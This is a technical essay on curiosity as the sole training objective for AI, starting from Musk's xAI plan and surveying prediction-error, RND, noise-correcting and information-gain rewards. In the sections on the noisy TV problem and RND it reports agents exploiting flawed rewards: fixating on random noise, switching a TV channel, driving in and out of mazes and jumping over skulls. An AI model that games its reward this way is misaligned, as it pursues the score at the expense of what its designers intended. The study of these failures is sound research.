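# Curiosity as a training objective for AI: the loss, the data and the problem of measuring understanding

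## The proposal, and the parts of a training signal

A pure-curiosity objective trains an AI system by rewarding only learning or understanding, with no reward for other goals such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Researchers have built curiosity-like rewards for decades, mostly to help an agent with some other task. Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of making curiosity the whole purpose of a very capable AI, and he launched the company xAI with that idea in July 2023.

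*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reported that Musk wanted an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as smart as a human, with the overarching purpose of understanding the universe. He thought the safest kind would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He expected such a system to find a world with humans more interesting than one without them, and so to keep humanity around. Scott Alexander disputed this within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

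The obvious alternative to curiosity is to give the AI a morality, which Musk didn't want to do for two reasons. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, he pointed out that somebody would have to judge whose morality to use. He also worried that a system that had learned a moral code would have learned most of what it needs to do the opposite. As CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* reports it, anyone who makes Luigi, the video-game character, risks also creating his evil double, Waluigi. Curiosity looks attractive by comparison because it seems to need no moral judgement from the builder, but whether that is true depends on details that the slogan leaves out.

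Musk has restated the plan several times since without making it much more specific. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2026), recorded in February, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on it. Musk said xAI's mission was to understand the universe and derived the rest from that: "You have to be curious and you have to exist." He reasoned from existing to spreading intelligence, and from curiosity to wanting to see where humanity will go. Patel replied that understanding, spreading intelligence and spreading humans look like three distinct directions. Musk answered that understanding contains the other two, since it needs intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness. A training process has to compute a single number, and these three goals would be scored differently, though Musk may be right about what a curious system would find useful. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026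 Podcast With Elon Musk*, similarly objects that the conversation shifts from understanding the universe to observing interesting things, which is a different target. In an October 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) gives in Chinese, Musk again named truth-seeking and curiosity, planted deep in the system, as the most important principle for a safe AI.

At the launch, someone mentioned the complaint that the mission was not concrete enough, according to a machine transcript on Readwise that is garbled in places. The reply was that understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics, so the aim is clear. Musk then listed things he would like explained, including dark energy, gravity and the absence of aliens. He proposed that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, and asked where the solution to the Riemann hypothesis was. Training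 repeatedly needs to determine which of two small adjustments to a half-trained network is better, and a list of desired achievements doesn't determine that.

An earlier curiosity plan was posted on an internet forum. One reader wanted to give feedback but could find no definition of the objective, so they asked for a sketch built from existing methods, which would let them argue against what the author really intended. The methods they named were machine learning and Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the short ones. When the author asked what this meant, the reader narrowed the request and asked how the plan would look for a machine that can only predict future observations. It is fair to ask this of any such proposal, including Musk's, although it is harder to answer than it seems.

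### What a training signal consists of

Suppose an agent is in a room with three screens and can watch one at a time. Each screen shows a new frame every second, either black or white. The left screen alternates between the two colors. On the middle screen, a fair coin flip decides each frame. The right screen endlessly repeats a pattern of eight frames, which was set by eight coin flips before the agent arrived. The agent knows all of this except the eight-frame pattern itself.

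The world model is the part of the agent that makes predictions. Here, it gives the probability that the next frame on the screen the agent is watching will be white. The policy is the part that chooses actions, which in this case means choosing which screen to watch. The data set consists of the frames the agent has seen and the choices that led to them.

The loss is a number for how bad a prediction was. The usual one for probabilities is

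loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model at 50 per cent loses 1. A model at 90 per cent loses about 0.15 if the frame comes as expected and about 3.3 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Learning then consists of gradient updates. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number in the model (each parameter), and an update moves every parameter a small step downhill:

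new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

Suppose the world model has one parameter for each of the eight positions in the right screen's pattern, and starts with a 50 per cent probability of white for each. The first frame is white. With a suitable step size, the update raises the probability for that position to 55 per cent, and the loss on the same frame would now be 0.86 instead of 1. The position comes up again eight seconds later, and the probability rises further. If the model also has a parameter for the middle screen, the same update raises that probability after a white frame and lowers it after a black one, but the average loss on that screen never falls below 1 over the long run.

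A reward is also a number, but it scores the agent's actions, while the loss scores its predictions. An extrinsic reward scores performance on an outside task. Knox, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning, gives two textbook cases: a grid of cells in which the agent loses 1 point for every step, and a board game that gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to increase its total reward over time, called the return. The training program computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own predictions or beliefs, so it needs no outside task. With either kind of reward, the update changes the policy so that choices that brought more reward than usual become more likely and choices that brought less become less likely.

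Language models go through both kinds of training. In pretraining, the data set is text that people collected beforehand and a program split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss and update are the same as above, but the possible outcomes are many thousands of tokens instead of black and white. The model has no control over what text it sees, like a world model trained on a recording of the screens. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions affect what it sees next, so the data depend on the policy. The feedback also contains less information than in pretraining, where the model learns what the right token was. A reward is one number for what the system did, and it doesn't show what reward other actions would have brought.

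Musk came closest to naming a loss when he said, in the Readwise transcript, that one should always try to "minimize the error" between what one thinks is true and what is true. No training process can measure that error directly, because nobody has the truth to compare against, but it can measure the error in predicting frames or tokens. With that substitution, the remark describes pretraining rather well, but it leaves out curiosity. If a policy is trained to minimize the same prediction error, the agent will watch the left screen forever, since the error there is zero. So the truth-seeking half of the slogan fits the world model and the curious half fits the policy. The policy needs its own score, which sends the agent to the right screen while there is something to learn there and away afterwards.

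### Bits, and two kinds of uncertainty

The unit of the loss above is the bit. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip. An outcome with a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits, as much as three flips. Entropy is the average surprise of a source for someone who knows its probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A screen that is white 90 per cent of the time, at random, has an entropy of 0.47 bits per frame, and no predictor can get its long-run average loss below that.

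Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. On the right screen, it is 8 bits when the agent walks in, one for each unknown frame. An ideal reasoner would have none left after watching for eight seconds, though gradient descent takes longer. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is noise that remains however much data the agent sees. On the middle screen, it stays at 1 bit per frame.

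The loss on a single prediction doesn't distinguish the middle screen from the right one. When the agent first turns to either screen, its world model gives each outcome a probability of 50 per cent, so the loss is 1 bit whatever happens. A score that separates the two needs more information, perhaps how the loss changes as the agent watches, or a record of what the model hasn't yet learned.

The middle screen has a well-known precedent in an example by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, which a University of Oxford lecture handout retells. An agent with a camera meets a screen of white noise. By the classic definition of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, the screen is rich in information because no shorter description of the signal exists. If curiosity were just a drive to consume information, the agent ought to find the screen fascinating. The handout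 argues instead that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and that knowledge is a way for an agent to become adapted to reality. That seems closer to what people mean by curiosity, but it is not yet a formula.

### Curiosity as a help and curiosity as the whole objective

Most work on machine curiosity adds two rewards together:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

with β setting how much the curiosity counts. An agent in a large maze with one prize at the far end earns nothing from outside until it stumbles on the prize, and the intrinsic part keeps it exploring until then. Ady (2023), in *Specific Machine Curiosity*, traces the hopes for this to human learning, which curiosity appears to motivate and guide, and notes that researchers have introduced many curiosity algorithms but rarely compare them with one another. Some people doubt that the extra term is necessary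 at all. In the discussion around *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, one argument is that curiosity is a learned ability like any other. Agents will pick it up if exploring raises their reward, and won't if they can solve the environment without it.

A pure-curiosity objective sets the extrinsic term to zero, so the intrinsic reward has to be right without an outside task to expose its flaws. When there is such a task, a bad intrinsic reward tends to produce a bad result that designers notice, such as an agent that stares at noise and never reaches the prize. If curiosity is the only objective, that same agent may get the highest score available.

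By this definition, xAI's model Grok is probably not an example. (Grok now comes from SpaceX; *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release of a new version in September.) Patel assumed in his questions on the Dwarkesh Podcast that xAI trains by reinforcement learning with a verifier, which checks whether the model has solved a given puzzle, and Musk didn't object. Solving a given puzzle is an outside task. It is also unclear whether Musk wants the pure version. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, and in a December 2026 interview, again in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he praised a different goal for an AI, maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole.

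### What a specification has to supply

A plan that meets the forum reader's request has to supply a learner, a source of data, a score and question weights.

The learner consists of the world model, the policy and the rules that update them. What counts as reducible depends on the learner. A world model with only one parameter for the whole right screen can never represent an eight-frame pattern, so for that learner the screen is no more reducible than noise.

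The data could come from the room, a library or a laboratory. Musk's remark to Patel that "reality is the best verifier" only partly answers where the data should come from, because it doesn't specify which parts of reality the system gets to test.

The score is the formula that turns the learner's predictions or beliefs into a reward. It can reward surprise, the amount learned, or something else, and different formulas can reward the same case differently. In *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, the blogger tarun360 describes a strange event that an agent learns to predict perfectly after watching it for a day or two. The usual intrinsic rewards then give the agent no reason to look further, while a human scientist would grow more puzzled every day and might spend a lifetime looking for an explanation.

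Question weights set how much each thing that could be known counts towards the score. Suppose the room has a fourth screen, which will show a single frame that is white if some long-sought particle exists and black if it doesn't. That frame is worth at most 1 bit. The pattern on the right screen is worth 8 bits, because it was set by eight coin flips, though nobody has any reason to care about it. An agent that counts bits and has time for only one of the two will choose the pattern. It will choose the particle only if someone makes that question count for more than eight times as much per bit.

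Musk has touched on this problem himself. In the December interview in Huxiu, he drew a lesson from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer gives the ultimate answer as 42 but nobody knows the question. The lesson was that finding the answer is often the easiest step once the problem has been defined precisely. He also told the interviewer Nikhil Kamath, according to a transcript from The Singju Post, that the questions we don't know to ask are probably the most important. If he is right, no list of weights written in advance can cover those questions, so the specification needs a rule for weighting questions that nobody has posed yet. That rule will contain its writer's judgement about what is worth knowing. Musk objects to programming morality because one has to ask whose morality it is, and the same objection applies to this judgement.

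## Prediction error as the reward

The simplest way to make an agent curious is to pay its policy for its world model's mistakes. In the room with the screens, each second then goes like this. The policy picks a screen, and the world model gives a probability for white and for black. The frame appears, and the training program computes the loss. It uses this number twice. The world model's update lowers the loss on such frames, while the policy's update makes choices that led to a large loss more likely. The reward is

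r = −log₂ p(observation | history, action)

where the history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. The formula is the same as for the loss, so the policy earns whatever the model loses.

The policy is therefore trained to raise the prediction error, and the model to lower it. The policy goes where the model predicts badly, which supplies the data the model needs to improve. Once the model has improved, the reward there disappears and the policy has to look elsewhere. On the right screen, each of the eight unknown frames gives an ideal learner a reward of 1 bit and later frames give none, so the agent doesn't need to be told when it has finished. This works well as long as the model can learn to predict what the policy finds.

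Schmidhuber proposed using prediction error as the reward in 1990, with one neural network as the controller and another predicting the effects of its actions. The title of a paper from the following year, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, refers to an agent that is curious while its errors are large and bored once they have gone. He soon noticed that some errors never go away in an environment with randomness. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, also from 1991, used such an environment and rewarded expected improvement in prediction instead of error. Much later work returned to the raw error, largely because it is easy to compute.

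### Choosing what to predict

The formula doesn't specify what an observation is. If it is a camera image, the model has to predict every pixel. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never learn to predict where each leaf goes, so it will keep getting rewards for watching them. Pathak and colleagues wanted a reward that covers only what the agent controls and what can affect the agent, such as somebody else's car.

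Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. A forward model gets the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features. The reward is the forward model's error:

r = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

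with η setting the scale. This is still −log p in disguise. If the prediction is a bell curve of fixed width around a best guess, −log p equals the squared error times one constant plus another.

The inverse model determines what the agent can be curious about. The encoder learns from the inverse model's error, so it keeps information that helps identify the action, and nothing trains it to keep information about the leaves. An encoder that learned only from the forward model's error could reduce that error to zero by turning every image into the same list of numbers. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a world model's encoder on both errors, using the inverse model to prevent this collapse.

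Pathak and colleagues first tested whether ICM helped an agent with an external task, finding a vest in a nine-room maze from the game Doom. When the agent started 270 steps away, the version without curiosity never found the vest and the ICM version always did. From 350 steps away, the ICM version succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, while a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. When the researchers covered 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise, the pixel-predicting version did much worse, but the ICM version still got a perfect score.

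Pathak and colleagues then removed the outside reward. In Super Mario Bros., the agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict. It got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 key presses in a precise order to cross. Pulkit Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that the agent died there every time, and that once it had learned to predict this perfectly, it stopped being curious about going further. Extra training on the third level made an agent trained on the first level worse. It could get no further, its reward fell almost to zero, and its policy slowly deteriorated. A reward of zero can mean that nothing is left to learn or that the agent can't reach what is left, and the policy's update is the same in both cases.

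The filter is a problem for an AI that is supposed to understand the universe. A distant galaxy neither responds to the agent's actions nor affects the agent, so the filter would remove it along with the leaves. Pathak and colleagues argue that an agent has no incentive to know about such things. That is reasonable for an agent playing Mario, but it would rule out most of astronomy, including the dark energy on Musk's list.

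### Playing without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two mazes, two simulated robot tasks and a game of Pong in which a curious agent controlled both paddles. They hid the score from the agents and used it only for evaluation. They also hid the signal that a game has ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by staying alive.

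Agents with inverse-model features collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Agents with features from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70 per cent, while predicting pixels worked badly everywhere. The Pong rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. With 2,048 copies of Mario running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

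Beating a random agent is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suspect that the good results owe much to how people designed the games. In Breakout, a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The longer the game lasts, the more complicated the remaining pattern gets, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so an agent looking for surprises plays well by accident. Designers put new things along the path to success because human players are curious too, and there is no reason to expect a library or a laboratory to be laid out the same way.

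### The noisy TV problem

The following table shows the reward an ideal learner gets for watching each screen for 100 frames. The last screen shows whether a long-sought particle exists, and here its frame stays the same throughout.

| Screen | Reward over 100 frames | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| Left: alternates | 0 | 0 |
| Middle: fair coin | 100 | 0 |
| Right: eight-frame pattern | 8 | 8 |
| Particle: one fixed unknown frame | 1 | 1 |

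The coin gives the agent a hundred times as much reward as the particle but teaches it nothing. Even a screen that is white 90 per cent of the time, at random, gives 47 bits on average, and its total reward passes the pattern's after about 18 frames. A frame of the unknown pattern gives as much reward as a coin flip, so the agent would lose no reward by learning the pattern first. But it has no reason to do so, and afterwards it would go to the coin and stay there.

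Real learners are slower than the ideal one, so they receive more reward for the same discovery. If the model halves its remaining doubt with every frame, its total reward from the particle screen is about 1.8 bits instead of 1, because the discovery produces prediction error over several frames.

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. As Burda and colleagues point out, the expected reward under a perfect world model is the entropy of whatever happens next, so the agent seeks out the noisiest thing it can find. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that before the model is perfect, the expected surprise is the information gained plus that entropy. A weak learning algorithm, a model that is too small or missing information can have the same effect even when the source isn't random. For example, the key and the original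 text fully determine an encrypted message, but if the cipher is good, the message looks like the middle screen to an agent without the key.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze. The maze had nine rooms, and agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the last one, plus a curiosity reward. Without the television, they reached the goal almost every time. Adding the television and an action that switched it to a random channel slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The reward for reaching the goal gave agents an incentive to leave the television, which a pure-curiosity objective would not provide.

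Inverse-model features didn't solve the problem, even though they had worked despite the white noise in Doom. This is probably because the agent couldn't control the noise in Doom but could change the channel. Features that help identify the agent's actions will tend to include the effects of a remote control.

The same kind of trap can occur without an added television. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found one in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives through mazes robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. A purely curious agent with inverse-model features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. Its score was a misleading sign of how well curiosity was working, since it rose when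 banks happened to reappear on top of the car, even though the agent was exploring less and less of the maze.

### Asking a question that has an answer

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) keeps prediction error as the reward but changes what the agent predicts. In Random Network Distillation (RND), a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same list, and its error is the reward. The error tends to be small for observations like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

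A model's prediction can be wrong for four reasons. The model may have seen too little similar data, which is the cause that curiosity should reward. The answer may be random, the model may be too limited or lack information, or training may have failed to find a good solution. The random network always gives the same output for the same image, and the predictor can be large enough to copy it, which rules out randomness and an inadequate model as causes of error.

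Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent trained on the game's score plus the RND bonus averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. An agent whose bonus was the error in predicting the next observation scored only 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near the boundary the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it into the other room. With the RND bonus as their only reward, agents consistently found more than half of the level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21.

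Once the RND agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in its past data. The agent also almost never learned to save keys for the two doors at the end of the level, because that meant leaving nearer doors locked for a distant benefit.

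The more basic problem with RND as a whole objective is that the predictor learns to copy an arbitrary function, which teaches it nothing about how the game works. In the room with the screens, an RND agent that sees one frame at a time would stop earning reward from the coin after seeing one black and one white frame, as it should. But it would stop earning reward from the eight-frame pattern at the same moment, because that also consists of black and white frames. RND rewards unfamiliar sights, while much of understanding consists of finding the order in familiar ones. A television with enough different pictures can also still trap an RND agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Mario and Space Invaders an action that replaced the game image with random photographs, and it trapped both the RND agents and those using inverse-model curiosity.

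### Subtracting the noise

A more direct repair is to estimate how much of the error is noise and pay only for the rest. The world model of Mavor-Parker and colleagues outputs a best guess for each pixel and also a variance, which is the squared error it expects from noise. The reward is

r = squared error − η × predicted variance

averaged over the pixels. To train both outputs, they use a loss that is, in its simplest form,

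loss = squared error / (2 × variance) + ½ log(variance)

A high variance makes the first term small and the second one large. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so predicting a high variance for everything doesn't minimize it. If black is 0 and white is 1, the best guess for the coin screen is 0.5. Every frame then has a squared error of 0.25, the model learns a variance of 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is zero. In the games with the random photographs, the agent with this reward did better than all the others. Without the photographs, RND and inverse-model curiosity still did better.

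However, the estimate can include error that the model could learn to remove. Before the particle screen lights up, a sensible model gives white a probability of 50 per cent. The surprise will be 1 bit and the model's uncertainty about the frame is also 1 bit, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero. A model whose uncertainty estimates were always exactly right would earn an average reward of zero everywhere, however much it was learning. The reward should subtract only the uncertainty that will remain after learning, but nobody knows that in advance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the estimate will exclude learnable error. They add that the variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which a curious agent seeks out.

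Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, aim at that remaining error:

r = current error − estimated error once the model has finished learning

A separate network, the critic, estimates the second term. After each update of the world model, the program measures the new error on the same observation and trains the critic to predict it. The critic only has to learn how hard an observation is to predict, which is easier than predicting the observation itself. If the estimate is always zero, the formula reduces to prediction error.

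They tested this on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each show a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the others show new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's error on the learnable half:

| What guided the agent | Final error |
|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pictures | 6.84 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
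| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that had learned nothing and predicted a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. So the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the world, and moving at random would have been far better. The result clearly demonstrates the noisy TV problem, although random movement is a strong competitor on an open grid with no obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested their method on anything more complex.

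If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, it can correct itself, because the reward there stays too high, the agent keeps coming back, and each visit gives the critic more data. Overestimating the noise looks more dangerous, because the reward is then too low, the agent stays away, and the critic never gets the data that would correct its estimate. The method also counts any error that the model can't reduce as noise. Bhaskara and Wang present that as an efficient use of a limited model, and on a grid it is, but a system meant to solve the hardest questions in physics would ignore them for the same reason.

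### How well it works now

Elmoznino and colleagues call the surprise reward "simple but surprisingly effective" in deterministic environments and say it fails in stochastic ones. Other recent experiments mostly agree. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered in a simple driving task. They then added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

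| Reward | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 91% | 13% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus predicted variance | 33% | 13% |

Their own method, which rewards learning progress, fell only from 77 to 67 per cent. They call robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem.

RND sometimes does better than this. In a noisy-TV test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), its success rate at the task dropped by about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a goal-directed method. But the RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91 per cent of all possible states, compared with 36 per cent for the other agent, but the television's random pictures counted as states, so the higher figure doesn't show that it explored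 well.

The variance-subtracting agent in the table did poorly even without noise, which suggests that subtracting variance can remove a lot of useful curiosity. The method can also be slow to stop rewarding noise. In a separate test with handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that its rewards for predictable and random images took about 400 training steps to settle at zero, compared with about 150 for their own method. Until then, the random images could bring higher rewards than the predictable ones. An agent in a small test environment may face this delay only once, but one that keeps exploring would face it again with every new kind of noise.

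## Information gain as the reward

The noise-corrected rewards above try to remove noise from the prediction error, whereas information gain is computed from the agent's beliefs. The agent gives a probability to each hypothesis about how its world works, and the reward for an observation is how much it changes those probabilities. On the middle screen, every hypothesis the agent considers predicts a fair coin, so no frame can favour one hypothesis over another, and the reward is always zero.

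Let θ be the facts the agent doesn't know, such as the eight frames of the right screen's pattern. Let h be the history so far and s the next observation. Bayes' rule gives the new beliefs:

p(θ | h, s) = p(θ | h) × p(s | h, θ) / p(s | h)

Hypotheses that predicted s better than the average gain probability, and the others lose it. The information gain is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the beliefs after and before the observation:

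gain = Σ p(θ | h, s) × log₂ [p(θ | h, s) / p(θ | h)]

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same and positive otherwise.

A policy has to choose before it sees s, so it needs the average gain over everything it might see. This average is the mutual information between the observation and the unknown facts:

I(s; θ | h) = H(s | h) − H(s | h, θ)

H(s | h) is the surprise the agent expects, and H(s | h, θ) is the surprise it would still expect if it already knew θ, which is the noise. Subtracting the predicted variance failed on the particle screen because it also removed the uncertainty that the frame would have resolved. Information gain subtracts only the noise. On the same screen, the agent expects 1 bit of surprise and would expect none if it knew whether the particle exists, so its reward is the full bit.

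### A coin that may have two heads

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent thinks each is equally likely. It gives heads a 75 per cent probability, so the expected surprise of the first toss is 0.811 bits. If it knew which coin it had, it would expect 1 bit of surprise from the fair one and none from the two-headed one. An average of 0.5 bits of the expected surprise is therefore noise, and the remaining 0.311 bits are information gain.

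Tails comes up a quarter of the time. It proves that the coin is fair and brings a full bit. Heads raises the probability of the two-headed coin to two-thirds, which is worth only 0.08 bits. As the agent keeps tossing, the expected totals grow like this:

| Tosses | Surprise | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 1.549 | 1 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 3.399 | 2.5 | 0.899 |
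| 10 | 5.994 | 5 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 51.000 | 50 | 1.000 |

The surprise grows forever, but the gain levels off at 1 bit, because the agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it had. Whatever experiments the agent runs, its total expected gain can't exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs.

In a single run, the rewards can add up to more than that. If heads comes first and tails second, the rewards are 0.08 and 1.58 bits, because the first toss moved the agent towards the wrong answer and the second had to move it back. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements several idealised agents, defines the gain as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which keeps the total within 1 bit in every run. But this reward can be negative, even when the evidence is valid. An agent that is 90 per cent sure the coin is fair becomes less sure when it sees heads, and would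 lose 0.22 bits. The two definitions have the same average, so an ideal planner would act identically under either.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He wanted a way to choose between experiments when the aim is to learn about the world rather than to make a decision. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) used a similar idea as a reward in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. Their agent estimated how likely each action was to lead from one state to another, and its reward was how much each step changed those estimates.

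An agent that always picks the most informative next step can explore badly, because an uninformative step may lead to informative ones. For example, the agent learns almost nothing from picking up a key, but the key may open a laboratory. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, therefore had the agent plan ahead. Ordinary planning methods work here because the expected gains of successive steps add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence. According to Elmoznino and colleagues, the paper showed that maximising information gain is the optimal way to explore, in that it reduces uncertainty about the environment as quickly as possible.

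### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent is based on AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict its environment and maximises an outside reward. Orseau kept the induction but replaced the outside reward with the goal of exploration.

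The agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could produce. Each hypothesis ν starts with a weight of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simple worlds get more weight. The agent predicts with the weighted average, called ξ:

ξ(observation) = Σ weight of ν × ν(observation)

The class is probably wide enough to include our universe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that no evidence suggests the universe is uncomputable.

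The agent has two main versions. The entropy-seeking version gets a reward of −log₂ ξ for each observation, which is the prediction-error reward with an ideal predictor. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version, whose reward is the information gain about which hypothesis is true.

In a deterministic environment, somebody who knew the true hypothesis would never be surprised, so the noise term is zero and both rewards have the same average. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, summarise the proven result for this case, which is that as time goes on, each version does as well by its own reward as the best possible policy.

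The proof for the entropy-seeking agent no longer applies when the environment contains randomness, because this agent has the noisy TV problem. When Aslanides put a source of noise in a small maze, the entropy-seeking agent got stuck on it, and so did a variant with a limit on the reward for rare events. The information-seeking agent explored normally.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information. They also prove that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because once trapped it could no longer learn about anything elsewhere. Finally, they prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this last guarantee, because it learns the value of its own way of acting and may never find out about the alternatives. Since much of science concerns what would happen if somebody did something, the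 result about actions not taken seems the most relevant to an AI that is supposed to understand the universe.

Even this agent may never become certain. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can't rule it out before Tuesday, and on Wednesday a version with a later date will still be possible. Such hypotheses have small weights because they need longer programs, but the weights don't reach zero.

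Neither agent can be built as defined, because no program can compute the universal prior. Leike and Hutter give a short proof by contradiction. If a program could compute the prior, a second program could use it to write a sequence of zeros and ones, always choosing a digit to which the prior gives a probability of at most 50 per cent. The ideal predictor, which uses the prior, would lose at least 1 bit on every digit, so its total loss would grow without limit. But the prior is a weighted average of hypotheses, and the sequence is one of them because a program generates it. If its weight is w, the predictor's total loss can't exceed −log₂ w bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

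Leike and Hutter prove only upper bounds on how hard the agents themselves are to compute. A program can produce a series of answers that eventually gets close to a nearly optimal policy, but nobody can tell when it has run for long enough. Their bound for an exactly optimal policy is weaker, so there may be no ordinary program that can approach one even in this way. They expect that this weaker bound can't be improved.

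### Dependence on the prior and the hypotheses

One reason Aslanides gives for studying these agents is that knowledge is an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", which is a large exception. The table below shows four agents about to toss the same coin.

| What the agent believes at the start | Expected gain from the first toss | Limit on total expected gain |
|---|---|---|
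| Fair or two-headed, 50 per cent each | 0.311 | 1 |
| Fair 99 per cent, two-headed 1 per cent | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| Certainly fair | 0 | 0 |
| Any probability of heads, all equally likely | 0.279 | none |

If the coin has two heads, the agent that is certain it is fair will have a prediction error of 1 bit on every toss and learn nothing. Its information gain stays at zero because it gives no probability to any other hypothesis. A low reward can therefore mean that the agent already knows the truth or that the truth isn't among its hypotheses.

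The last agent has the opposite problem. The quantity it is measuring has infinitely many decimal places, so it can go on measuring the coin forever. The returns fall quickly because each further bit takes about three times as many tosses as the agent has already made, and an agent with anything else to study would soon switch to that. But if all the questions in its world were of this kind, information gain would give it no reason to prefer a new law of nature to another decimal place.

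Aslanides's maze shows the same dependence in a working agent. A dispenser stands on one of at most 100 squares and gives something out on 75 per cent of visits. In one set of hypotheses, there is exactly one dispenser and only its location is unknown. An agent with these hypotheses can learn at most 6.6 bits and has nothing left to learn once the dispenser has given something out. In another set, each square may or may not have a dispenser, independently of the rest. With these hypotheses, the information-seeking agent was still exploring after 200 steps, long after it had visited every square it could reach, because one visit that yields nothing doesn't prove that a square has no dispenser.

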